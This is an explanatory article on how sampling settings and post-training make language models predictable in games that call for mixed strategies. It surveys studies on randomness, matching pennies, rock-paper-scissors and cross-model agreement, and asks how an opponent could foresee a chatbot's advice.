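| Temperature 0.6 | 80% | 20% |
| Temperature 0.35 | 92% | 8% |
| Temperature 0.35, then top-p at 0.9 | 100% | 0% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

Top-p has no effect at a temperature of 1 because A's probability is below the 0.9 threshold. Below a temperature of about 0.39, A reaches the threshold by itself, so top-p removes B.

Ordinary sampling settings can therefore hide a minority answer completely. Karouzos and colleagues sampled all their models at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. With those settings, a model that gives two words probabilities of 86 and 14 percent would never produce the second. This may have hidden some of the variety in each model, but it doesn't explain the differences between the models, because they all had the same settings.

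Decoding can even change which action a model recommends most often, because it selects words rather than actions. Suppose replies recommending A always start with the same word, which has a probability of 40 percent, while replies recommending B start with either of two other words, at 30 percent each. The model recommends B 60 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, but greedy decoding always recommends A because it picks the most likely first word.

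### Why a higher temperature is not enough

Raising the temperature can undo some of the concentration, but the gaps in post-trained models may be too large. Jang and colleagues found gaps between GPT-4o's two highest logits ranging from 3.75 to more than 16. A gap of 14 means odds of about 1.2 million to 1. Turning it into a 70/30 split requires

$$T=\frac{14}{\ln(0.7/0.3)}\approx 16.5.$$

At the software's maximum temperature of 2, the gap falls to 7 and the less likely answer appears about once in 1,100 replies. Even for the smallest gap, a temperature of 2 gives a split of about 87/13, and a 70/30 split would require a temperature of 4.4.

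Allowing a temperature of 17 would not help, because temperature also raises the probability of every irrelevant token. Suppose a model has 32,000 other tokens, each with a logit 25 below A's. At a temperature of 1, they have almost no chance of appearing. At 17, they have nearly all the probability, and only about one reply in 5,000 would start with A or B. Applying top-p after temperature would keep most of the irrelevant tokens, and applying it before would remove B. Text can start to break down at much lower temperatures. When Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories at a temperature of 1.4, it sometimes produced non-words and fragments of code.

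Suppose the software allows only the words "A" and "B", which removes the nonsense. A higher temperature then moves the odds towards 50/50, whatever the game. The guard needs 75/25, and the temperature that achieves this depends on the model's original odds:

| Model's original chance of A | Temperature that gives 75% |
|---|---|
| 99% | 4.2 |
| 90% | 2.0 |
| 75% | 1.0 |
| 60% | 0.37 |
| 40% | none |

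The last row has no solution because temperature never changes which answer is more likely. In the other rows, the guard could find the right setting only if she already knew both the model's odds and the equilibrium odds. A small change in the prompt could alter the model's odds, and a change in what the burglar stands to gain would alter the equilibrium odds. If the goods at site A became three times as valuable, she should cover it nine nights in ten, and every temperature in the table would be wrong.

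## Can language models play a mixed strategy when they need one?

The guard can use temperature to get the right odds only if she already knows those odds. An advisor that chose for her would have to find the right odds and then choose unpredictably in line with them. Researchers have tested both abilities with small games in which any fixed choice loses to an opponent who expects it. Without help, language models usually make nearly the same choice every time, often just after working out that they should randomize.

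### An opponent who reads the odds

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the 8 and 70 billion parameter base models of Meta's Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions of each. Meta produced one of the four. The other three came from Tulu, a public post-training recipe, and had gone through supervised fine-tuning, DPO, or the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, so these results are for models that are now more than two years old.

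West and Potts first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers. The base models and every post-trained version gave 7 more often than any other number, but the post-trained versions were roughly ten times as far from even odds by a standard statistical measure. Larger models did worse than smaller ones in every version.

Asking for ten numbers in one reply evened out the totals, but the post-trained models avoided repeating numbers. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers usually include about three repeats, and only about one set in 650 has none. For every post-trained model, a list with no repeats was the most common result. Someone who had seen the first nine numbers of such a list could narrow the tenth to two.

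The models then played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against an adaptive opponent, a program that read the exact probabilities of the model's next move and played whatever beat the most likely one. The program did not see which move was randomly drawn. In a second game, hide-and-seek, the model picked one of seven hiding places and the program searched the most likely one. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

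| | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's post-trained version | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

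The base model did best in all four columns but was still far from safe. The program found Meta's larger post-trained model in 69 percent of the hide-and-seek rounds, compared with 14 percent for a player who hides at random. In rock-paper-scissors, post-trained models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, a pattern the base models did not consistently show.

These scores are close to a worst case, because few real opponents can read a model's probabilities directly. Both games also call for even odds, so they don't test whether a model would find the right odds in a game that calls for uneven ones.

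### A game with uneven odds

In November 2026, Foster tested much newer models on the matching pennies game that Goeree and Holt had tried on people. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. Every prize is a multiple of a base prize $u$, and $k$ sets the size of one of Row's prizes. Each cell lists Row's prize first.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
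|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $ku,\ u$ | $u,\ 2u$ |
| Row plays Bottom | $u,\ 2u$ | $2u,\ u$ |

Suppose Row plays Top with probability $p$. Column then expects

$$pu+2(1-p)u=(2-p)u$$

from Left and $(1+p)u$ from Right. If $p$ is above one half, Column does better with Right, and if it is below one half, with Left. Only $p=1/2$ leaves Column nothing to exploit.

Suppose Column plays Left with probability $q$. Row expects $(1+(k-1)q)u$ from Top and $(2-q)u$ from Bottom. These are equal when $kq=1$, so Column should play Left with probability $1/k$. Raising Row's large prize from $2u$ to $8u$ therefore leaves Row's probabilities at one half but lowers Column's probability of playing Left from one half to one eighth. A model that sets its probabilities using only its own prizes will get them wrong.

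### The opponent's gain and the principal's loss

Let $k=8$, and suppose an advisor always tells Row to play Top. Column can then play Right every time and earn $2u$, compared with $1.5u$ in equilibrium, while Row earns $u$ instead of $1.875u$. Row loses $0.875u$, which is more than the $0.5u$ Column gains.

The two amounts differ because the total prize money is not constant. The prizes add up to $9u$ if the players choose Top and Left, and to $3u$ otherwise. In equilibrium they play Top and Left one time in 16, but never if Column always plays Right. At $k=2$ every cell adds up to $3u$, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

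At $k=8$ the opponent's gain can be much smaller or much larger than the loss:

| Advice | Opponent's best response | Opponent's gain | Principal's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row always plays Top | Right | $0.5u$ | $0.875u$ |
| Column always plays Right | Bottom | $0.125u$ | $0.5u$ |
| Column always plays Left | Top | $6.125u$ | $0.5u$ |

An advisor who always recommended Left would hurt Column as much as one who always recommended Right, even though Row gains 49 times as much from Left. An opponent with more to gain has more reason to study the advisor, but the gain is a poor measure of how much the advice hurts the principal.

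### Do models choose the right odds?

Foster's prompt described a single simultaneous choice against "another participant" and listed everyone's prizes in dollars. It named the actions with letters and did not mention equilibrium or randomizing. Each model played both roles, with $k$ at 2, 4 and 8. To separate strategy from habit, Foster wrote 12 versions of every prompt with different letters and listing orders, and ran each version 10 or 40 times in fresh conversations. The table shows how six models played at $k=8$ when they reasoned before answering and had no randomizer. The last column averages over all values of $k$ and both roles.

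| Model | Top as Row (equilibrium 50%) | Left as Column (equilibrium 12.5%) | Opponent's gain over equilibrium payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 0.0% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4% | 1.6% | 21.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5% | 23.1% | 23.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 99.7% | 14.7% | 24.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.9% | 46.9% | 56.2% |

As Row, every model went for its own large prize, as people had in Goeree and Holt's experiment. At $k=2$, where neither action has an advantage, the other five models chose the first-listed action in at least 96 percent of their replies as Row, almost as consistently as Gemma.

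Nemotron's Column play shows the same pattern at $k=8$. It chose the first-listed action in 95.5 percent of all its Column replies, so its 47 percent mostly reflects the order in which the prompt lists the actions, not a mix with the wrong odds. When the prompt lists Left first, a Row player who knows this can play Top and get $8u$ almost every time, more than four times the equilibrium payoff. This is a large part of why Nemotron's opponents gain so much.

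Gemini has the lowest figure in the last column but is not the safest advisor in every role. As the Column player at $k=8$, it always played Right, which raises Row's payoff only slightly above its equilibrium value but lowers Column's by a third.

Foster calculated the gains without a live opponent. He randomly split the replies to each prompt into two halves, used one half to find the opponent's best action, and measured what that action would have earned against the other half. The choice of action was based on at most 20 replies to the exact prompt, and only five for the three commercial models. Access to a randomizer reduced the gains for all six models, but four remained exploitable.

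An opponent may not need the exact prompt to predict a model's choice. When the models reasoned and the payoffs favored one action, wording usually made little difference. Gemma, for example, chose Top in all 40 replies to 65 of its 72 Row prompts at $k=4$ and $k=8$, so someone who knew only the prizes could have predicted those choices.

### More reasoning, less variety

Reasoning made the models' play less varied. As Row at $k=8$, Qwen3.8 chose Top in 65 percent of its answers when it answered immediately and 99 percent when it reasoned first. Nemotron's share of Top rose from 55 to 97 percent.

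The immediate answers were no closer to deliberate mixing, because they depended on irrelevant details. As Row at $k=4$ with a base prize of \$100, Gemma chose Top in exactly half its immediate answers, but it chose Top every time the prompt listed that option first and never when the prompt listed it second. As Column at $k=8$, Gemma chose Left in 21 percent of its immediate answers with a base prize of \$10, 40 percent with \$100 and 25 percent with \$1,000, although the base prize does not affect the equilibrium. Raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1.5 increased the overall share of Left in this role from 28 to 32 percent, further from the correct 12.5 percent.

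Foster read 48 replies from Gemma, Qwen3.8 and Haiku in games with uneven odds. In every reply, the model worked on the equilibrium mix, nearly always correctly, but then argued for a single action. In one, Gemma noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then wrote "But since I have to pick one" and chose Top. In others, the model picked the action with the larger equilibrium probability, as if the odds ranked the actions.

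These replies are defensible as advice to a single player. The prompt said that the decision was a one-time choice, and because of the indifference puzzle, a person who picked Top against an equilibrium opponent would have lost nothing. But a model gives its answer to everyone who asks, so opponents can learn it even if each principal plays only once.

Gemini's replies also relied on contradictory expectations. As Row, it usually expected Column to play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile, but as Column, it expected Row to play Top for the large prize, so it played Right. Two people who both followed Gemini's advice at $k=8$ would almost always end up at Top and Right, where Row earns $u$.

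These results may not apply to other models or situations. The three commercial models are smaller members of their families, and a larger model might choose better, although the larger models West and Potts tested were no better at producing random numbers. The game is well known to researchers, and Gemini mentioned Goeree or Holt in its reasoning in 42 percent of its Row replies at $k=4$ with the \$100 base prize. Models may play differently in a situation they do not recognize, or if told that an opponent has been studying them.

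### Following odds that the prompt supplies

To test only whether the models could carry out a given mixed strategy, Foster removed the opponent and the prizes and told the models to choose one letter with a stated probability, from 1 to 99 percent, and the other letter the rest of the time.

With reasoning and no randomizer, four of the six models chose the more likely letter in every reply whenever the odds were uneven. The other two, Luna and Nemotron, did so about 99 percent of the time. Reasoning made this worse too, raising Qwen3.8's average error from 9 to 18 percentage points. A guard who told one of these models to send her to site A three nights in four would go there every night or almost every night.

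In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to return 1 with a specified probability and 0 otherwise, repeating each request 100 times. As the requested probability of a 1 passed 50 percent, the models switched abruptly from almost never returning 1 to almost always returning it. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 1 only twice in 100 tries when the requested probability was 45 percent. Setting the temperature to its maximum made almost no difference.

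The stated odds even overrode strong preferences for particular words. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose between "sun" and "moon" with equal odds, it favored "sun". But when the prompt listed "sun" first and gave it odds of 49 percent, the model never chose it. An opponent therefore only needs to know which option has the higher odds in a principal's instructions, not the exact odds.

Showing the models their earlier choices replaced this pattern with others. Besides the alternation described earlier, Foster found that Gemma and Qwen3.8 filled quotas, keeping each letter's count in a sequence at or near its expected number. In all 48 sequences of ten choices at even odds, Gemma chose each letter exactly five times, while fair draws would do so in about 12. When one letter should have come up a third of the time, Gemma chose it exactly three times in 44 of the 48 sequences. An opponent who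 kept count could often predict the last few choices.

Yang and Zhang saw a similar correction within a single reply. When they asked for two choices at once, the first was as fixed as before, and the second often compensated for it. Longer lists had better averages, but their totals still varied too little between lists.

### Knowing the equilibrium and playing it

Earlier work also found a gap between what models can work out and what they do. Silva (2024), in *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*, asked a small model, Mistral v0.3, for the equilibrium of ordinary matching pennies, and it correctly answered 50/50. But over 1,000 plays, it chose heads 78 percent of the time. Explicitly instructing it to play the equilibrium raised this to 82 percent.

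The model could play heads and tails equally often by writing a short program that flipped a fair coin. Silva then changed the prizes so that the model should have played heads only one time in five, but it wrote another fair coin flip. An opponent who always played heads would average 3 points a round against that program, instead of 0.6 against the correct mix. The opponent's gain would not reduce the model's own average, which would be zero in both cases.

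More recent models have the same problem in rock-paper-scissors. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Randomness*, tested 20 models and found that they could state the equilibrium of one third for each move but did not play it. Even when the options had no meaning, the models favored certain positions in the list. OpenAI's o1 leaned toward the first, DeepSeek-V3 toward the middle, and DeepSeek-R1 toward the first and last. An opponent who knew which model was playing could therefore tell which bias to expect.

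How a question describes the situation can also affect whether a model looks for a mix at all. Yang and Zhang gave five models a version of matching pennies in which choosing heads puts \$1.50 at stake and tails puts \$1. The right strategy is to choose heads 40 percent of the time. The models could work out this mix but did not follow it.

Yang and Zhang then turned a similar game into a business decision, which is closer to what someone might ask an advisor. A startup and a large competitor each choose between a luxury and an affordable product. The startup earns \$10 million if it alone chooses luxury, \$15 million if it alone chooses affordable, and nothing if both make the same choice. By choosing luxury with 60 percent probability, the startup can guarantee an average of \$6 million, whatever the competitor does.

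With this framing, the models seemed much less likely to consider a mixed strategy, and their choices became erratic. In a reply that Yang and Zhang reproduce, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that the competitor would try to block the \$15 million option, so it recommended luxury. That works if the competitor reasons no further, but a competitor who reads the same recommendation will also choose luxury, and the startup will earn nothing. Results from well-known games may therefore make models look better at finding equilibria than they would be in practice.

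### Looking inside the model

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, looked for what inside a model makes it depart from equilibrium. Their main evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The only equilibrium is for both to defect, so this game does not call for a mixed strategy.

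Three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters cooperated in every round when they had to answer immediately, while a smaller one, Llama 3 8B, almost always defected. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a pattern of internal activity in the smaller model and, by adjusting the pattern's strength, varied the probability of cooperation from zero to 93 percent. The larger models stopped cooperating consistently when the actions were called "Circle" and "Square" instead of "Cooperate" and "Defect".

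This circuit does not explain why models fail to mix, because adjusting it did not control the small model's choices in matching pennies. The larger models were told in the prompt that 50/50 was the equilibrium of that game, and they chose each side about half the time, but they did it by alternating. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos attribute the failure to play equilibria to a circuit triggered by words rather than to a lack of ability. That may be right for the prisoner's dilemma, but their other results suggest that the models lack the ability to mix. In 12 randomly generated games whose only equilibrium was mixed, none of the four models came close to it. In five of these games, two copies of the 8B model using greedy decoding repeated the same pair of moves from the second round on, so one copy lost every remaining round.

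### Exploiting other players' patterns

Models can be much better at predicting opponents than at being unpredictable themselves. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four models play rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple programs for 300 rounds at a time. They compared the results with those of 411 people who had played against the same programs.

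Some of the programs followed a fixed rule 90 percent of the time, such as playing whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 beat these programs more often than people did, largely because they found the patterns sooner. Given enough rounds, people reached similar win rates. The fourth model, the open-weight GPT OSS 120B, did worse as the game went on. Neither the people nor the models exploited the most complex program.

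Wang and colleagues also used an automated search to find short programs that predicted each player's moves. The best simple program for people tracked how often the opponent had played each move. The best simple programs for the two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 also tracked which moves tended to follow which. These programs fit the data well, but they do not prove that the models work this way internally.

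Beating an opponent who follows a fixed pattern does not require a mixed strategy, so these results are compatible with Foster's. A burglar can use the same skill to study the guard's patterns.

The stronger challenge to Foster's results comes from programs that learned from a player's past moves and tried to beat the next one. The two hardest programs pushed people and GPT OSS 120B below the win rate expected from random play. They did not exploit Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5.1, which did slightly better than random play. This is the best evidence that a model can avoid exploitation over a long game without a randomizer. But the programs looked only for simple sequences in past moves, whereas West and Potts's opponent could see the model's probabilities for its next move. Someone who can run a copy of a model may find it easy to predict even if it is too complicated for these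 programs.

### Deciding when to randomize

Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, gave models random choices they could use, to separate the decision to randomize from the ability to do so. In Yang's game, each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In each round, both players secretly pick an unused horse, and the faster horse earns its player a point. If one player picks at random from the remaining horses, each of the other player's horses is equally likely to meet any of the seven, so the other player's order of play doesn't affect their average score. Picking at random is therefore an equilibrium strategy.

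Before every move, the software privately suggested a random horse, which the model could accept or ignore. Yang tested five models under three prompts: one that told the story of an ancient Chinese horse race and encouraged clever tactics, one that only described the rules, and one that stated that random play was the equilibrium. The two weaker models, GPT-4.1 mini and Doubao 1.5 Pro, mostly chose their own horses under all three prompts. The three stronger models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the random suggestions more often when the prompt included the equilibrium, especially when playing one another.

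This shows that stronger models can follow advice to randomize, but the prompt had already given them the strategy. Without that hint they were less reliable. After reading the version with the story, o4-mini correctly guessed that random play was the equilibrium, then began to suspect that the best strategy was more complicated. The experiment was also small, with ten tournaments for each pair of models.

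Against weaker opponents, the stronger models stopped randomizing and played fixed strategies that exploited the opponents' habits. This won them more games and is sensible against a player who will not adapt. It is riskier against one who might, because the opponent could play predictably at first to draw the model into a fixed strategy, then exploit that strategy.

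## Can an opponent foresee the advice by asking the same or a similar model?

The program that beat Llama 3.1 at rock-paper-scissors could read the exact probability of each move the model might make next. A burglar with an ordinary chatbot account sees only the chatbot's answers, and how much they help him depends on how often they match the answers the guard gets.

### Copies of one model

Foster ran his matching pennies prompts in fresh conversations, so two replies to the same prompt show what two people would hear if they consulted the same model separately. The table gives the percentage of such pairs that gave the same action when the models reasoned first and had no randomizer. As before, $k$ sets the size of Row's large prize.

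| Model | Row, $k=2$ | Row, $k=8$ | Column, $k=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Gemma 4 | 100 | 99 | 75 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 100 | 94 | 87 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 | 90 | 73 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97 | 95 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94 | 98 | 100 |
| Two equilibrium players | 50 | 50 | 78 |

Row should choose each action half the time, so two copies playing well would agree half the time. The actual copies almost always agreed, but copies of Qwen3.8 without reasoning agreed only 60 percent of the time as Row at $k=8$.

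High agreement can result from optimal play. At $k=8$, Column should play Right seven times in eight, so two perfect players in that role would agree 78 percent of the time. Agreement above the equilibrium rate shows that a model is more predictable than it should be, but how much an opponent gains from that depends on the payoffs.

### What a guess is worth

In matching pennies with stakes of one penny, an opponent who guesses right with probability $q$ expects to win $2q-1$ pennies a round.

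An opponent who asks a copy of Haiku or Luna once, with the same prompt, will guess Row's action correctly 97 percent of the time and win an average of 0.94 pennies a round, out of a possible 1. Foster's game at $k=2$ is the same game in other units, because the winner gets $2u$ and the loser gets $u$. With a base prize $u$ of \$100, the opponent would average \$197 instead of the \$150 he gets in equilibrium.

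A single answer is less useful when the model's preference is weaker. If the advisor chooses its favored action with probability $p$, a copy gives the same answer with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, and the opponent's expected gain is

$$2\big(p^2+(1-p)^2\big)-1=(2p-1)^2.$$

If the opponent knew which action the model favored, he would always bet on it and gain $2p-1$. Against the chatbot that recommends the left door 70 percent of the time, he would gain 0.16 pennies a night from one query and 0.40 from knowing the favorite.

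To find the favorite, the burglar can ask many times and go with the majority. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the majority of $n$ independent answers is misleading:

$$P(\text{wrong favorite})\le e^{-2n(p-1/2)^2}.$$

At $p=0.7$ the bound is $e^{-0.08n}$, which falls below 5 percent at 38 queries. The bound overestimates the error, which by exact calculation is about 5 percent after only 15 queries. The table applies the bound to other values of $p$.

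| Chance of the favored action | Gain from one query | Gain from knowing the favorite | Queries that guarantee 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.80 | 10 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 0.40 | 38 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 0.20 | 150 |
| 55% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 600 |

An opponent needs more observations to find the bias in a model that is close to fair, and gains less by exploiting it. Foster concludes that relatively few observations of a model can be enough for an opponent to find a profitable response.

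All of this assumes that the surrogate model has the same probabilities as the advisor. If it doesn't, the burglar can learn more about the surrogate by asking it more often, but the surrogate won't predict what the guard will do any better.

### Different models

The experiments in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* compared copies of one model with pairs of different models. In November 2025, the researchers put 12 open-ended requests to 16 models, such as naming any city, color, disease or letter of the alphabet. They used three versions of each request:

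- In the picking version, the model only had to give a valid answer.
- In the coordination version, it earned a reward if another model gave the same answer.
- In the divergence version, it earned a reward if the other model gave a different answer.

Each model answered every version of every request 50 times. The researchers also recruited 301 people in the United States, assigned each to one version, and offered a \$1 bonus. The table shows how often two answers matched, as a percentage.

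| Version | Copies of one model | Different models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | 58 | 36 | 14 |
| Coordination | 72 | 52 | 31 |
| Divergence | 27 | 8 | 4 |

Models responded to the rewards. They named 1 about 6 percent of the time when any valid number would do, but 79 percent of the time when they were trying to match.

The divergence results matter most for a principal who is trying not to be found. Suppose someone asks a chatbot where to hide a spare key, and a thief asks another copy the same question. If the experiment's rates applied, the thief would find the key on his first try about a quarter of the time, even though the chatbot was trying to avoid a match. If he asked a different company's model, he would find it on his first try about one time in 12. Asking the same model many times and looking in the most common place would work at least as well, on average, as asking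 it once.

Models varied widely around these averages. In the divergence version, copies of Gemma 3 matched 93 percent of the time, slightly more than when they had no reason to differ, while copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched 11 percent of the time. Most models' written reasoning showed that they understood the task and were looking for an obscure answer, but two copies often settled on the same one.

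Pairs of models that agreed more in the picking version also tended to agree more in the divergence version. An opponent who has seen some of the advisor's answers to harmless questions could therefore look for a surrogate model that gives similar ones.

The researchers tried several ways to make the answers differ:

- **Temperature.** For the ten models that could be tested this way, the highest available temperature reduced agreement between copies in all three versions, and the lowest increased it. Even at the highest setting, the models matched more often than people when they were trying to differ. The effects were smaller between different models.
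- **Personas.** The researchers told the models to answer as particular people, using the age, sex, occupation, ethnicity and education of 50 human participants. Copies then behaved more like people but still matched too often in the divergence version. Between different models, personas did not reduce matches in that version at all.
- **Information about the other player.** Telling a model that it was facing an identical copy of itself reduced matches in the divergence version by only two percentage points.

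The persona results suggest that principals cannot rely on a few personal details in the prompt to make a common chatbot's advice unique to them. However, the experiment used models that are now more than a year old, and nobody was trying to exploit their answers. Most of the requests also had many more possible answers than the guard has doors, so the percentages do not apply directly to her choice.

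### Similar texts from many models

Longer answers also converge across models, although researchers disagree about how much. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations and asked each of more than 70 models every question 50 times. They compared the answers using a score like the meaning score described earlier, except that higher scores mean more similar texts.

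For 79 percent of model-question pairs, the model's answers had an average similarity to one another above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family once wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page.

In the study's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. When plotted, the 1,250 answers formed two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

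*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three of the study's main claims. It first tested the claim that the metaphors for time form two groups, using 750 answers from 15 newer models and 2,150 from 43 of the models in the original study. A language model identified what each answer compared time to.

| Comparison | Newer models | Original study's models |
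|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The description of two groups was wrong. A river was by far the most common metaphor in both sets, but the rest were spread across many others. Among the newer models, a sculptor (18 percent) and a pickpocket (16 percent) were both more common than a weaver, and many metaphors were rarer, such as a glacier (3 percent). The percentages for each set need not add up to 100, because some answers contained several metaphors and others used neither a river nor a weaver.

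The second claim concerned how surprising the similarity scores are. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for pairs of answers to unrelated questions, which are only 0.1 to 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same question will score higher than that because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. Some convergence remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

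The third claim was that only changes in training can fix the problem. Jiang and colleagues had tested just one alternative, a different sampling method, and Schaeffer and colleagues argue that nobody had shown that this method increases variety. Just rewording the prompts raised the measured variety.

The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* makes more careful claims than the passages its critics quote. It describes two "visually prominent regions" in the plot, says the unrelated pairs only give a sense of the scale, and presents training as one part of the remedy.

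The correction to the first claim makes the models look more predictable to an opponent. Someone who guessed "river" without asking any model would have been right about 80 percent of the time with the newer models and 90 percent with the older ones. But the topic of time is an extreme case. Across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, the most common idea made up about 39 percent of the answers.

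Neither study shows that models are less varied than people on these questions. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small sample of human answers but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of them. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may just be repeating a human habit. If so, AI may not be making culture more uniform, but the opponent's guess is right just as often.

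### Shared mistakes

Models often agree because they are right, so agreement alone is weak evidence that they share arbitrary preferences. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both had answered incorrectly. They used published results from two leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests.

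| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more when they came from the same company or shared the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more with each other, even after accounting for company and architecture. If this pattern continues, an opponent may find it easier to substitute one leading model for another as models improve.

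In some pairs, the two models nearly always gave the same answer when both were wrong. The rate was 97 percent for a Llama model that can process images and the text-only model it was probably based on. It was more than 99 percent for Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An opponent without access to the advisor might therefore find a near-copy under another name.

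These results are only indirect evidence about strategic advice, because they concern wrong answers to exam questions. An exam question has a right answer, whereas the guard's chatbot should sometimes recommend one action and sometimes the other.

### How much agreement should we expect?

Agreement can also come from the questions themselves. Suppose two models each answer 70 percent of the questions on a test correctly. If their successes were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on

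$$0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=58\%$$

of the questions. Now suppose half the questions are easy, so that each model gets 95 percent of them right, and half are hard, so that each gets 45 percent right. Both models still score 70 percent overall, but they would now be right or wrong together on about 70 percent of the questions. Neither model has become more like the other.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much this matters using data from the same two leaderboards. They fitted a statistical model that gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, then measured how much of the agreement between AI models remained unexplained. Including difficulty greatly reduced the unexplained agreement, and some pairs agreed slightly less than the statistical model predicted.

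This does not prove that the models are independent. The researchers had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions that expose it will look hard. Unexplained agreement was almost absent when Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, but it appeared once they added models from other companies. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement. They recommend that researchers justify their baseline in advance, include a varied set of models and questions, and check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable baselines.

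The HELM data were not enough to tell whether the models were independent or shared the same blind spots. But in the Hugging Face data, models clustered more by developer and family than by their strengths in particular subjects, which suggests that some of their similarity comes from shared origins.

The burglar benefits when the models agree, whatever the cause. If both send the guard to site A because its goods are obviously worth more, the surrogate has predicted the advice correctly, even if a researcher would attribute the match to the question rather than to any similarity between the models. The right baseline for the guard is how often two players would agree if each chose independently using the equilibrium odds. That is 50 percent for two equal doors and 62.5 percent for the two unequal sites, where she should cover A three nights in four.

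The reason her chatbot agrees with the burglar's does matter when she looks for a defense. Switching to another company's model may help if the two agree because they come from the same developer, but it will not help much if the question tends to get the same answer from every model.

### What a surrogate model lacks

The burglar's surrogate model may lack the guard's prompt, her private facts or any extra training her employer has given the advisor. He also cannot learn from it whether she will follow the advice. No study seems to have hidden each of these from an opponent in turn and measured how much worse the opponent's predictions become. Foster leaves open whether the biases persist in other settings and whether adaptive opponents learn to exploit them.

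His data do allow a rough estimate for small changes in the prompt, because they cover the 12 versions of each game and the three base prizes. The overall share of each action gives the rate at which two copies would agree if each received a version chosen at random. The table compares this rate with their agreement on identical prompts, again with reasoning and no randomizer.

| Model and role | Identical prompts | Versions chosen at random |
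|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, Row, $k=2$ | 97% | 50% |
| Nemotron, Column, $k=8$ | 87% | 50% |
| Luna, Row, $k=8$ | 95% | 95% |
| Qwen3.8, Column, $k=8$ | 97% | 97% |

In the first two rows, the models mostly chose whichever action came first in the prompt. A burglar who did not know the order would do no better than a coin toss, and one who assumed the wrong order would nearly always be wrong. In the last two rows, the models favored one action because of the prizes, so hiding the wording would not protect the principal. Even in the first two rows, hiding it may not work for long. If the guard always lists her doors in the same order, a burglar will eventually be able to work out that order from her past moves.

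A larger change to the prompt can make the advice harder for an opponent to predict. In another test from *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, the researchers told models to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. Two copies that both used this method gave the same answer 12 percent of the time. When one copy used the list and the other answered the ordinary divergence request, the rate was 4 percent. An opponent who did not know about the list would therefore have guessed right a third as often as one who did.

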